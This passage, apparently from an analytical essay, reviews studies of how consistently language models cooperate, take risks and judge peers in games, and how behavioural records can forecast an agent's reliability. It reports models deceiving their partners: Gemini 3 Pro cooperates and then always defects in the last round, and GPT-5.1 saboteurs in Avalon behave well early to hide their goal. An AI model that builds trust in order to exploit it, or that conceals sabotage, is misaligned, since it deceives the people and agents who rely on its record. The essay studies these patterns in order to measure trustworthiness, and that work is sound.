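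Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso calls this a 48-fold difference, but that ratio depends heavily on the lowest rate. If GPT-5 Nano had cooperated 3% of the time, the ratio would have fallen to about 24, while the gap would have narrowed only from 70 to 68.5 percentage points.

Most models responded strongly to the other player's last move. The table gives cooperation rates in percent for seven of them:

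| Model | Overall | After cooperation | After defection | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9 | 91.7 | 4.1 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
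| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

These are "if … then …" patterns of the kind that Mischel and Shoda found in children. They predict Opus 4.6's next move much better than its overall cooperation rate does. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, had the reverse pattern, cooperating 14.3% of the time after cooperation and 22.2% after defection.

#### The effect of different opponents

Most models reciprocate, so their overall cooperation rates depend on their opponents, which differed between models in Affonso's study. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as "always defect", five times per match. The nine frontier models played only the fixed strategies, once each.

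Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time, and the larger Claude models about 70%. Affonso suggests that cooperation may grow with a model's capability. But Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in 72% of the rounds that preceded its choices, and Haiku's in only 50%. If both models had faced opponents who cooperated half the time, and had responded to them as they did here, Opus would have cooperated in about 49% of rounds after the first and Haiku in about 37%, shrinking the gap from 32 points to 12. This calculation may overcorrect, because some opponents reciprocate, so a cooperative model makes its opponents more cooperative.

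GPT-5 Nano's low rate doesn't depend on its opponents in this way, because it defected almost always, whatever they did.

#### How much one game reveals

Based on the published figures, a single trial (one game against one opponent) has an estimated reliability of about 0.25 as a measure of a model's overall level of cooperation. Among the 16 models that played each other, average cooperation rates had an SD of about 16 points. A single model's rate typically varied across trials with an SD of about 28 points. Reliability is the variance between models divided by the sum of the two variances, which is 270 ÷ (270 + 792) using the unrounded SDs.

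A reliability of 0.25 is about the size of the correlations that Mischel reviewed in people. Part of the variation between trials is common to all the models, since nearly all of them cooperate less against an opponent that always defects. Ranking models within one fixed match would therefore be more reliable than 0.25 suggests. Averages over hundreds of trials are far more reliable still, but only for opponents and games like those in the study.

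#### Which measures go together

Affonso found much smaller differences between models outside the cooperation games. In coordination games, where players mostly gain by matching each other's choices, all 25 models scored between 0.62 and 0.85. Competitiveness in auctions and similar games ranged from 0.28 to 0.38. Scores for strategic reasoning, measured with tasks such as guessing a number close to two thirds of the average guess, ranged from 0.54 to 0.90. A model's cooperation rate is therefore of little use for predicting how well it will coordinate or compete.

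Trust, which Affonso measured with the trust game and two related games, followed cooperation more closely. GPT-5 Nano was both the least trusting and the least cooperative model. Llama 3.3 70B was a clear exception. Its cooperation rate was only 19.9%, but its trust score was 0.59, above the Claude models' average of 0.57. Rankings of the seven developers by their models' average cooperation and average trust correlate at 0.18, but excluding Meta, which makes Llama, raises the correlation to 0.89.

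Affonso also concludes that how often a model cooperates is unrelated to how hard it bargains. This is based on a game in which two players each demand a share of 100 tokens and get nothing if their demands add up to more than 100. When models played each other, they demanded between 32% and 51%, regardless of how cooperative they were. However, the models that cooperate about 70% of the time did not play in those matches. Affonso reports that Claude models demanded 32% to 41% and that OpenAI's newest models demanded more, which would suggest that cooperative models do bargain less aggressively.

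Affonso calls these profiles "strategic personalities" and names the developer as the best predictor of cooperation. The published averages only weakly support the claim about developers. Differences between developers account for about 40% of the variance in cooperation rates among the 25 models, but randomly dividing the models into seven groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. With so few models, the difference isn't statistically significant. The four larger Claude models have nearly identical rates, between 69.0% and 71.5%, but OpenAI's eight models range from 1.5% to 53.7%.

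### Defection in the last round

According to the research Affonso cites, 10% to 20% of people still cooperate in the last round of a game when they know it is the last. Standard game theory predicts that two self-interested players who know when the game ends will never cooperate. In the last round, neither has any future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Cooperating in the second-to-last round therefore can't secure cooperation in the last, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round.

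Gemini 3 Pro applied the argument to the last round only. Its cooperation rate was 86.9% in round 1 and stayed above 54% through round 9, but in round 10 it cooperated in none of its 61 games. No one could have predicted this from the first nine rounds alone. The pattern is still highly consistent, because the model did the same thing every time it reached the last round.

GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern as Google's models, with its cooperation rate falling from 47.1% in round 9 to 1.5% in round 10. Sonnet 4.5's rate fell to 32.2% in round 10, although Affonso's abstract implies that all the larger Claude models kept cooperating. Three other large Claude models cooperated 56% to 59% of the time in that round.

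Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, citing references to fairness in their written reasoning. A simpler rule could also explain why Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in round 10, the last round. The model may respond to its opponent's previous move as it does in every other round, which would produce the 57% rate given that about 59% of opponents cooperated in round 9. Affonso accepts that the models may not reason backward from the last round when deciding whether to cooperate. To separate the explanations, a researcher could tell the model that its opponent will defect in the last round. A model that reciprocates should then defect more often, while one that values cooperation in itself might not.

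### Steady risk-taking and insensitivity to risk

Meyer and colleagues found that three risk tasks lost their internal consistency when the risky option's label or position varied. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless reports stable attitudes to risk in poker. In Texas Hold'em, players bet on who has the best hand, knowing only their own two cards and the shared cards. Two players must place bets, called blinds, before each hand.

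In a poker experiment, six copies of the same model played 30 sessions of 100 hands. The experiment measured how often a model entered a hand, meaning it chose to put money in before any shared cards appeared, and how often it raised the bet at that stage. GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro entered between 18% and 23%. Chance alone would make a rate of 20% vary by about 4 points between sessions, so the gap of more than 20 points is a real difference between the models.

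The differences mostly persisted when the opponents changed. When six different models played at the same table, four did not change their play significantly. GPT-5.4, the boldest, entered and raised more often than before, and Gemini, the most cautious, did so less often.

These results don't contradict Meyer and colleagues, because the poker study didn't test for a response bias. The instructions always listed the actions in the order fold, call, raise, and folding was always the cautious choice. A model that tended to pick the first action would look cautious in all 30 sessions. Poker play also depends on both willingness to take risks and skill in judging cards, so a model may fold often because it avoids risk or because it underestimates its hands.

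In six-player games against copies of itself, Gemini won 81% of the hands it entered. Rong and colleagues take this as a sign that it picks its hands carefully, but a model that enters a fifth of all hands would win about 80% of them even if it ignored its cards, because six identical players each win about one hand in six.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that raised the stakes by increasing the larger blind from 10 chips to 50, 100 and 200, while every player still started with 1,000 chips. Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered fewer hands at each step, with a total fall of about 14 points. GPT-5.4 mainly cut back on raising. Five of the six models adjusted their play in some way, which a preference for one label wouldn't explain.

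Gemini hardly changed. It also kept the same rates when the researchers cut only its own chips to 500 or 100. Rong and colleagues point out that a model may be steady because its policy suits many situations or because it ignores signals that should matter. Gemini's results fit either explanation. Higher blinds make it more expensive to enter a hand, but also to keep folding, because the forced bets use up chips faster, so it isn't obvious that a good player would enter fewer hands.

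A change in the cards would be a more informative test because the right response is clear. Any competent player enters more often with two aces than with two weak, unrelated cards. If Gemini does too, it responds to its situation and may have good reason to ignore the blinds. The researchers have published the full game logs, so anyone can check this without running new games.

Affonso's results include a clearer example of insensitivity. GPT-5 Nano was the most consistent of the 25 models as measured by spread between trials, with an SD of 4.2 points, compared with 33.6 for Opus 4.6. But it defected whether its opponent had just cooperated or defected, so it gave up the gains from mutual cooperation even with partners who would have cooperated in return. Opus's larger spread comes partly from treating different opponents differently, which is desirable in an agent that negotiates with many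 partners. As with questionnaires, a test of consistency in games therefore also needs to include changes that should alter the model's behaviour.

### Successive versions of a model

Affonso reports that cooperation fell steadily across generations of OpenAI models and rose steadily across generations of Google models. The OpenAI series is, in order, GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, so two of its four steps go from a Mini to a smaller Nano of the same generation. The table lists each product line separately, and the models within a line played the same kinds of opponents.

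| Product line | Cooperation rate, from older to newer |
|---|---|
| GPT Mini | 50.3% (4o), 38.5% (4.1), 6.3% (5) |
| GPT Nano | 15.1% (4.1), 1.5% (5) |
| Full-size GPT | 53.7% (4.1), 23.0% (5.3), 48.4% (5.4) |
| Gemini Flash | 8.3% (2.0), 28.5% (2.5), 56.8% (3) |
| Gemini Pro | 56.2% (3), 35.7% (3.1) |
| Claude Sonnet | 69.0% (4.5), 70.9% (4.6) |
| Claude Opus | 70.4% (4.5), 71.5% (4.6) |

The small GPT models became much less cooperative, while cooperation in the full-size ones fell and then mostly recovered. Google's Flash models became more cooperative, but its Pro model's cooperation fell 20 points between versions 3 and 3.1. Neither developer's models changed consistently in one direction, so the last change in a product line is a poor guide to the next.

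Affonso warns that a company replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would get a model that "defects 33 times more frequently". The figures don't support this, because GPT-4o Mini already defected 49.7% of the time and no model could defect much more than twice as often. GPT-5 Mini defected 93.7% of the time, or 1.9 times as often, and cooperated about one eighth as often. The factor of 33 is the ratio between the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano. The change to GPT-5 Mini is still large enough to matter to a company that uses the model to negotiate, especially if the provider switches models without announcing it.

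Turning on extended reasoning in the same model changed cooperation far less than most of these version changes did. It lowered the cooperation rate by 0.5 points in Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash. These two comparisons provide no evidence that longer reasoning was the main cause of the differences between versions.

An average can hide a change between versions, just as it can hide unsteady agents in a group. The Claude models look the most stable in the table, but Claude Sonnet's cooperation in the last round rose from 32.2% to 58.9% between versions 4.5 and 4.6, while its overall rate rose by less than two points.

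## What a record of past behaviour is evidence of

Someone deciding whether to rely on an agent rarely has a controlled experiment, only a record of what the agent did in whatever situations arose. If the agent cooperated in 95 of 100 recorded choices, the probability that it will cooperate in the next one is usually below 95%. Similarly, the pupil with the top mark in one exam will probably do slightly worse in the next. Extreme results tend to be partly due to luck or favourable circumstances, which may not recur.

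### Pulling a record towards the average

Truman Kelley published a correction for this in 1927, for use in educational testing:

estimate = reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × population average

Wainer (2000), in *Kelley's Paradox*, explains that Kelley's formula moves a person's score towards their group's average, and moves it further the less reliable the test is. The estimate is the observed score when reliability is 1, and the group average when reliability is 0, because the scores then contain no information about how people differ. Brennan and Lee (2006), in *Correcting for Bias*, describe using the formula for the proportion of questions an examinee answers correctly, which has the same form as a cooperation rate.

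The difficulty is choosing which reliability coefficient to use, because one set of data has several, depending on the conditions one wants to generalize to. This was the case with the creative prompts that Haase and colleagues studied.

### A hundred choices in one situation or in ten

In this invented example, models cooperate in 70% of choices on average, and this average is the same in every situation. The variance between models is 0.04. Each model also cooperates more in some situations than its own average and less in others, and this model × situation variance is 0.06. The variance of a single choice around the model's rate in that situation is 0.11. An agent has cooperated in 95 of 100 choices.

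If all 100 choices came from one situation and the next choice will come from the same one, the model × situation variance counts as signal. The reliability is then (0.04 + 0.06) ÷ (0.04 + 0.06 + 0.11/100), or 0.99, and the forecast is about 95%.

When we estimate the agent's average over new situations, the same variance counts as error. The reliability falls to 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.06 + 0.11/100), or 0.40, and the estimate is 0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 70%, or about 80%. More choices of the same kind could not raise the reliability above 0.40, because they reduce only the last term, which is already close to zero.

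If the 100 choices came from ten situations instead, with ten choices from each, the model × situation variance would shrink to a tenth. The reliability would be 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.06/10 + 0.11/100), or 0.85, and the forecast for new situations would be about 91%.

| The 100 choices came from | Reliability for new situations | Forecast after 95% cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 situation | 0.40 | 80% |
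| 5 situations, 20 choices each | 0.75 | 89% |
| 10 situations, 10 choices each | 0.85 | 91% |
| 100 situations, 1 choice each | 0.96 | 94% |

With these variances, three choices from three different situations (0.41) are slightly better evidence about new situations than any number of choices from one. So a higher past rate doesn't always lead to a higher forecast. An agent that cooperated 88% of the time across ten situations has a forecast of about 85%, which is higher than the forecast for the agent that cooperated 95% of the time in a single situation.

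A forecast of 91% predicts the agent's average rate across situations. Its rate in one new situation would typically differ from that average by about 26 percentage points, because the record doesn't show how this agent departs from its general level there. A record that covers more situations makes the average more certain but barely reduces that gap.

Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, warns that the correction has a substantial drawback. It biases the estimates, which are generally too low for respondents who really are far above average and too high for those far below. But the typical error is smaller. When all the choices come from one situation, the raw rate differs from an agent's average over situations by about 25 points, and Kelley's estimate by about 16. Brennan objects that the first figure is an error of measurement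 and the second an error of prediction, so the comparison alone doesn't justify preferring the estimate, though prediction error is the relevant kind for someone who has to make a forecast.

Brennan also points out that a respondent has a different estimate for each group it belongs to. If models from the agent's developer average 90% and vary as much as models in general, the forecast from the single situation rises from 80% to 92%. The formula does not determine which group to use. A narrow group is more informative if it contains enough models to estimate its average. The four larger Claude models in Affonso's study had nearly identical cooperation rates, so their average would have been a good forecast for any of them before it had made any choices.

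### Stable rules that mislead

Kelley's estimate relies on the recorded situations being a fair sample of future ones. An agent that cooperates in every round except the last follows a perfectly stable rule. Someone who had watched only the first nine rounds of a thousand ten-round games would calculate a reliability close to 1, forecast cooperation in round 10, and be wrong every time. Gemini 3 Pro's complete defection in round 10 is a real example. Recording the first nine rounds of more games wouldn't correct the error, because the record still wouldn't include a last round.

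Some agents may behave well early on because others are keeping a record. Affonso compares the Gemini pattern to a strategy from economic theory in which a player builds a reputation for cooperating and exploits it at the end. The Gemini 3 models' written reasoning often included the words "trust" and "reputation" up to round 9, then switched to "strategic" and "defect". The models could have been following a plan, or they could have chosen each move separately and responded to the approaching end of the game only in round 10. Early-round reasoning that mentioned defecting in the last round would be better evidence of a plan.

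*Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) reports early good behaviour that concealed an opposing goal. Copies of GPT-5.1 played Avalon, a game in which a minority of players secretly try to sabotage the group's missions. Saboteurs let early missions succeed in 9 of 12 games with medium or high reasoning effort, and in 27 of 76 games with low effort.

A clean early record is weaker evidence of loyalty when saboteurs are more likely to hold back from sabotage at first. In the five-player version, two players are saboteurs, so a randomly chosen player has a 40% chance of being one. Suppose an observer could see that this player's first move helped the mission. The chance falls to 19% if saboteurs hold back 36% of the time, but only to 33% if they hold back 75% of the time.

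### Records kept by type of situation

An observer can keep a separate rate for each type of situation, much like the "if … then …" profiles that Mischel and Shoda drew up for children. Two rates, one for last rounds and one for all others, would describe Gemini 3 Pro's endgame behaviour far better than a single average.

When an agent reciprocates, as Claude Opus 4.6 does, its overall rate of cooperation largely reflects how its partners behaved, so it is often most useful to break down its record by what the partner did. Reputation theorists met the same problem long before language models. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) recounts that the simplest reputation systems score an agent only on its own past actions, while "second-order" systems also consider the reputation of whoever the agent was dealing with, so refusing to help a known defector needn't damage the agent's reputation.

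An average can also hide how strongly an agent reacts. In a second experiment, Lorè and colleagues sent agents standardised messages after different moves by the partner. For Gemma agents, the difference in effect between two of the messages was 11.9 percentage points after one move and −24.3 points after the other. If both moves had been equally common, the average difference would have been about −6 points, which would suggest that the choice of message hardly mattered.

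The details that belong in the record differ between models. *From Apology to Action* (2026) predicts whether an agent will apologise after a game, first from the current outcome alone and then with the previous outcome and earlier apologies added. Adding this history improved the predictions more for some models than for others.

Keeping a separate record for each kind of situation requires far more data. A record that distinguishes four kinds of task, two possible previous moves by the partner, last rounds from earlier ones, and two sets of tools has 32 entries, so a hundred observations would give each entry about three. Funder's warning about circular explanations also applies, since a category that never recurs can't be used to predict behaviour.

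Pooling information in agents' records can reduce this problem. *CADMAS-CTX* (2026), a method for deciding which agent should get a task, replaces a single score for each skill with a score for each context. When a context has few observations, it pulls that context's score towards a more general one, as Kelley's formula does.

In the invented example, the forecast after ten situations is a 91% chance that the agent will cooperate in an eleventh. If the agent defects the first time it meets that situation, the forecast drops to about 57%. If it then cooperates only once in the next four choices, the forecast is about 38%. The 100 earlier choices set the initial forecast, but a few choices in the new situation soon outweigh them because the model × situation variance is large.

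*CADMAS-CTX* acknowledges that its contexts are coarse and that it assigns them by rules of thumb, so cases near a boundary may end up in the wrong record. The problem is harder when nobody can observe the relevant condition. Ellawela's agents wrote notes about one another after each game, once they knew everyone's role. They called one player, Bob, "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was loyal and never after games in which he was a saboteur. Hindsight may explain part of the difference. Even if Bob did behave differently in the two roles, players in the next game wouldn't know which role's record to consult.

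### When a record expires

A record describes the system that produced it, including the weights, system prompt and tools. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration*, argue that an agent's reliability can vary substantially across prompts, contexts and tools, and that existing reputation systems often miss this because they were designed for people or networked devices. In the system they propose, each agent has a certificate and signs its own records. A signature establishes which registered agent submitted a record, but they note that it doesn't establish that the contents are true. The signature could also remain valid after an operator replaces the agent's model, unless the certificate names the version, prompt and tools.

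An old record can still be useful after a system changes. How much weight to give it depends on how well behaviour before such changes has predicted behaviour after them. If behaviour has the same average and spread in new versions as in old ones, one can multiply the weight on the old record by the correlation between old and new behaviour.

Affonso's figures include ten version changes within product lines. The old and new versions' cooperation rates correlate at 0.54, but at only 0.10 without the two Claude changes, in which the rates hardly moved. For the agent with a 91% forecast from ten situations, the forecast for its next version would be about 81% using the first correlation and 72% using the second, which is barely above the population average. Ten changes are too few for a precise estimate, but they give little reason to apply an old version's record to a new one without testing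 it, except perhaps in a product line that has been steady before.

The same applies to a new system prompt or set of tools. The longer prompts in the study by Einwiller and colleagues made several models more generous, and in Gringras's study the same scaffold moved two models' sycophancy scores in opposite directions by more than 16 points. But a small edit to a prompt may change nothing, so it would be wasteful to discard the whole record after every edit. An operator can rerun the agent in a sample of the old situations, including the most important ones, and restart the record if the results differ by more than chance would explain. This is easy for a company that controls the agent, but someone who meets the agent only in a marketplace may have to restart the record after such a change.

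If each new version begins with a clean record, an operator can erase a bad record by announcing a new version. A sensible starting forecast for an agent with no record is therefore the average for other newcomers, which may be lower than the average for all agents.

### How much reliability is enough

Many researchers treat 0.70 as the minimum acceptable reliability and cite a 1978 textbook by the psychologist Jum Nunnally. Lance, Butts and Michels (2006) point out in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria* that the book sets different standards for different uses. Nunnally accepted 0.70 in the early stages of research, to save time and effort, but recommended 0.80 for basic research. Where important decisions depend on an individual's score, he considered 0.90 the minimum and 0.95 desirable.

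Lance and colleagues found 40 articles in 11 journals that cited Nunnally for the 0.70 standard. Only four cited it in connection with early-stage research or developing a new scale. In the 1967 edition, Nunnally had set the standard for early research at 0.50 or 0.60, and he did not derive any of his standards by calculating the consequences of errors. Lance and colleagues conclude that adequate reliability will always be a judgement call.

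Translating the coefficients into errors makes that judgement easier. The table assumes that true scores and errors are normally distributed.

| Reliability | Chance of ranking two random agents correctly | Typical error, as a share of the spread in scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.87 |
| 0.40 | 72% | 0.77 |
| 0.70 | 82% | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 85% | 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 93% | 0.22 |

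A reliability of 0.80 is a reasonable target for research on how a trait relates to something else across many models. A leaderboard needs higher reliability, because neighbouring models on it have much closer scores than two models picked at random. At 0.80, about one random pair in seven is in the wrong order, and the errors are concentrated among models with similar scores.

A lower reliability can be enough for choosing a partner, because the alternative is to choose with no information. If someone picks the agent with the best record from a group, the expected gain over picking at random is proportional to the square root of the reliability. A reliability of 0.25, about the figure for a single trial in Affonso's study, therefore gives half the gain of perfect information. That is well worth having when a bad choice does little harm and the chooser can switch partners afterwards.

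High-stakes reliance calls for a reliability of 0.90 or 0.95, which in the invented example would take 16 or 34 situations, respectively, with ten choices in each. Someone about to let an agent make payments also needs an upper limit on its failure rate, because a reliability coefficient describes differences between agents, and an agent can rank first among 50 and still fail too often. After 100 independent choices without a failure, that limit is still about 3%, at 95% confidence. Lowering it to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 choices without a failure, and even then it holds only for situations like those in the record.

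### Whether agents learn who is competent

Agents increasingly have to judge one another, and the records they keep can be evidence of whether a partner is able to do the job or whether it will act in their interest. *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) has agents rate their partners separately on competence and warmth. It defines ability only as carrying out intended actions successfully, so that a model doesn't rate an uncooperative partner as incompetent.

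Competence should be the easier of the two to learn, since a partner's past accuracy depends less on who is asking. But *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that models made little use of past accuracy. The models answered maths or coding questions after seeing two peers' answers. They could also see the five previous rounds, in which one peer had always been right and the other always wrong. The researchers trained two models of about 3 billion parameters on this task, then reversed the peers for the final question, so that the peer with the perfect record was wrong.

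A model that relied on the history should have done much worse after the reversal. When the peers also gave their reasoning, accuracy changed by no more than about 5 percentage points. When they gave only answers, Qwen's accuracy on maths fell by 10.8 points, but Llama's rose by 8.2. The published maths scores are all multiples of 1/37, which suggests that the test had 37 problems. A fall of 10.8 points would then mean only four fewer correct answers.

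Ignoring the history was harmful because the models mostly weren't checking the answers for themselves. When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell below 50% in every case.

Zhou and colleagues then split the task in two. The model first wrote a profile of each peer from the history alone, then answered the question using the profiles instead of the history. Without any training, this raised Qwen's accuracy on coding questions from 50.0% to 75.7% and Llama's from 37.8% to 63.5% when the peers gave only answers. The history already contained the information, but the models needed a separate step to use it. The set-up was also unusually easy, because the history predicted perfectly which peer would be right.

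An agent that knows which peer to ask won't necessarily give a better answer. Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, gave six copies of a model one passage each. Two passages contained evidence for the question and four were distractors. Over three rounds, each agent chose a peer, read its answer and revised its own. Software recorded how useful each peer had been to each agent over 40 questions, and the researchers tested whether that record helped with the next 40.

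Agents with the record consulted other evidence holders more often than agents without it, by 4.9 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and 4.1 for Gemma 4 31B. Random choice would have given a rate of about 28%. But the accuracy of the final answers, scored from 0 to 100 by their overlap with the correct ones, changed by −1.3 points for Qwen and +0.2 for Gemma, and both confidence intervals included zero. For Gemma, agents with the record chose evidence holders (themselves included) 9.6 points more often than agents without it in the first half of the test, but only 2.2 points more often in the second half.

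All six agents ran on the same model, so the record reflected which agents had the evidence, not which reasoned better. In a further experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, Chu and colleagues moved the evidence to agents that had previously held distractors. The record's effect on accuracy was 1.4 points worse than when the evidence stayed with the same agents (95% confidence interval, 3.5 points worse to 0.7 points better). The experiment doesn't settle how much harm an outdated record does.

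Building a record can also require accepting a worse result at first. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) includes 15 scenarios in which the best first move has a worse immediate payoff but reveals how reliable the partner is. GPT-5.6 Sol chose that move in all 15, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 12, Claude Sonnet 5 in one and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. Models that chose the move with the better immediate payoff would have had less information about their partners in later rounds.

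### Whether agents learn who will cooperate

Showing models a stranger's past behaviour increases cooperation much less than having them play the same partner repeatedly. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, on four games in which defecting benefits the individual but harms the group. It reports results on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

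| Condition | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| One round, no history | 0.07 |
| Same partner throughout | 0.59 |
| New partner each round, with its last three rounds in view | 0.32 |
| The same, plus its earlier partners' histories | 0.23 |

The extra detail in the last row seems to have reduced cooperation, although the published margins for the last two rows overlap. In a smaller test, histories that covered fewer rounds also led to more cooperation. The researchers suggest that models may handle long histories poorly.

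The models defected in 80% to 100% of their choices when the partner had defected in its last round. They also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Partners had no history only in the first round, when the model had not yet seen anyone defect. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the record with the effect of the round, and the difference may not reflect distrust of cooperators.

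Low cooperation also doesn't establish that the models misread the records. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points, and defecting earns more points in any single round of the prisoner's dilemma. A model could therefore predict its partner's move perfectly and still defect. Asking the models to predict the partner's move before choosing their own would distinguish misreading the record from defecting to gain points. *SODE* (2026) describes a related test in which models play a single round with strangers of high, medium or low reputation, so hopes of meeting the same partner again can't explain any difference in cooperation.

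In Ellawela's Avalon games, reputation affected which players were chosen for mission teams. Over 50 games, the two players who had received the most compliments by game 20 joined 46% more teams in the remaining games than the two who had received the fewest. Excluding the times players picked themselves, the difference was 38%.

But those reputations were probably poor evidence. All five players were copies of the same model, and the game assigned loyal and sabotaging roles at random each time. Players earned most of their compliments for straightforwardness when loyal, so a good reputation at game 20 may largely have reflected how often a player had been assigned the loyal role. Apart from any differences that came from their names or separate memories, the variance between these agents was zero, so Kelley's formula would have given their records no weight. Some of the agents came close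 to this conclusion. In game 35, Bob warned that relying on past games was a trap if a trusted player had drawn the other role this time.

### How much a record is worth in practice

The case against relying on records starts with the strong effect of context on models. In Hung's study, differences between models that held in every format accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in stated preferences. In experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues, leaving a questionnaire in the conversation nearly reversed some models' sycophantic behaviour. On this view, no two conversations are quite alike, so almost every forecast is for a new situation, and a long record gives people unjustified confidence.

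Those who rely on behavioural records can reply that the same models are highly predictable when conditions match. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that a model's 20 answers to one request for advice agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. When behaviour depends on the situation, an average across situations is misleading, but sorting the record by situation makes it more informative, because behaviour varies less within each situation than across situations.

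Both sides can be right about the same agent. In the invented example, 100 choices from one situation have a reliability of 0.99 for that situation and 0.40 for others. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often future situations match recorded ones, and whether anyone can recognise a match before seeing the outcome. Companies with logs from deployed agents could measure this by sorting one month's records by situation, using them to forecast the next month's behaviour, and comparing the errors with those of a forecast from the agent's overall rate.

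I expect such a test to favour the sorted records when situations arise by chance, as ordinary customer requests do. The test would be less reassuring when someone chooses the situation deliberately. A caller who discovers that an agent gives in to false claims of authority can make the same claim every day, and the agent's record will then stop predicting its error rate.
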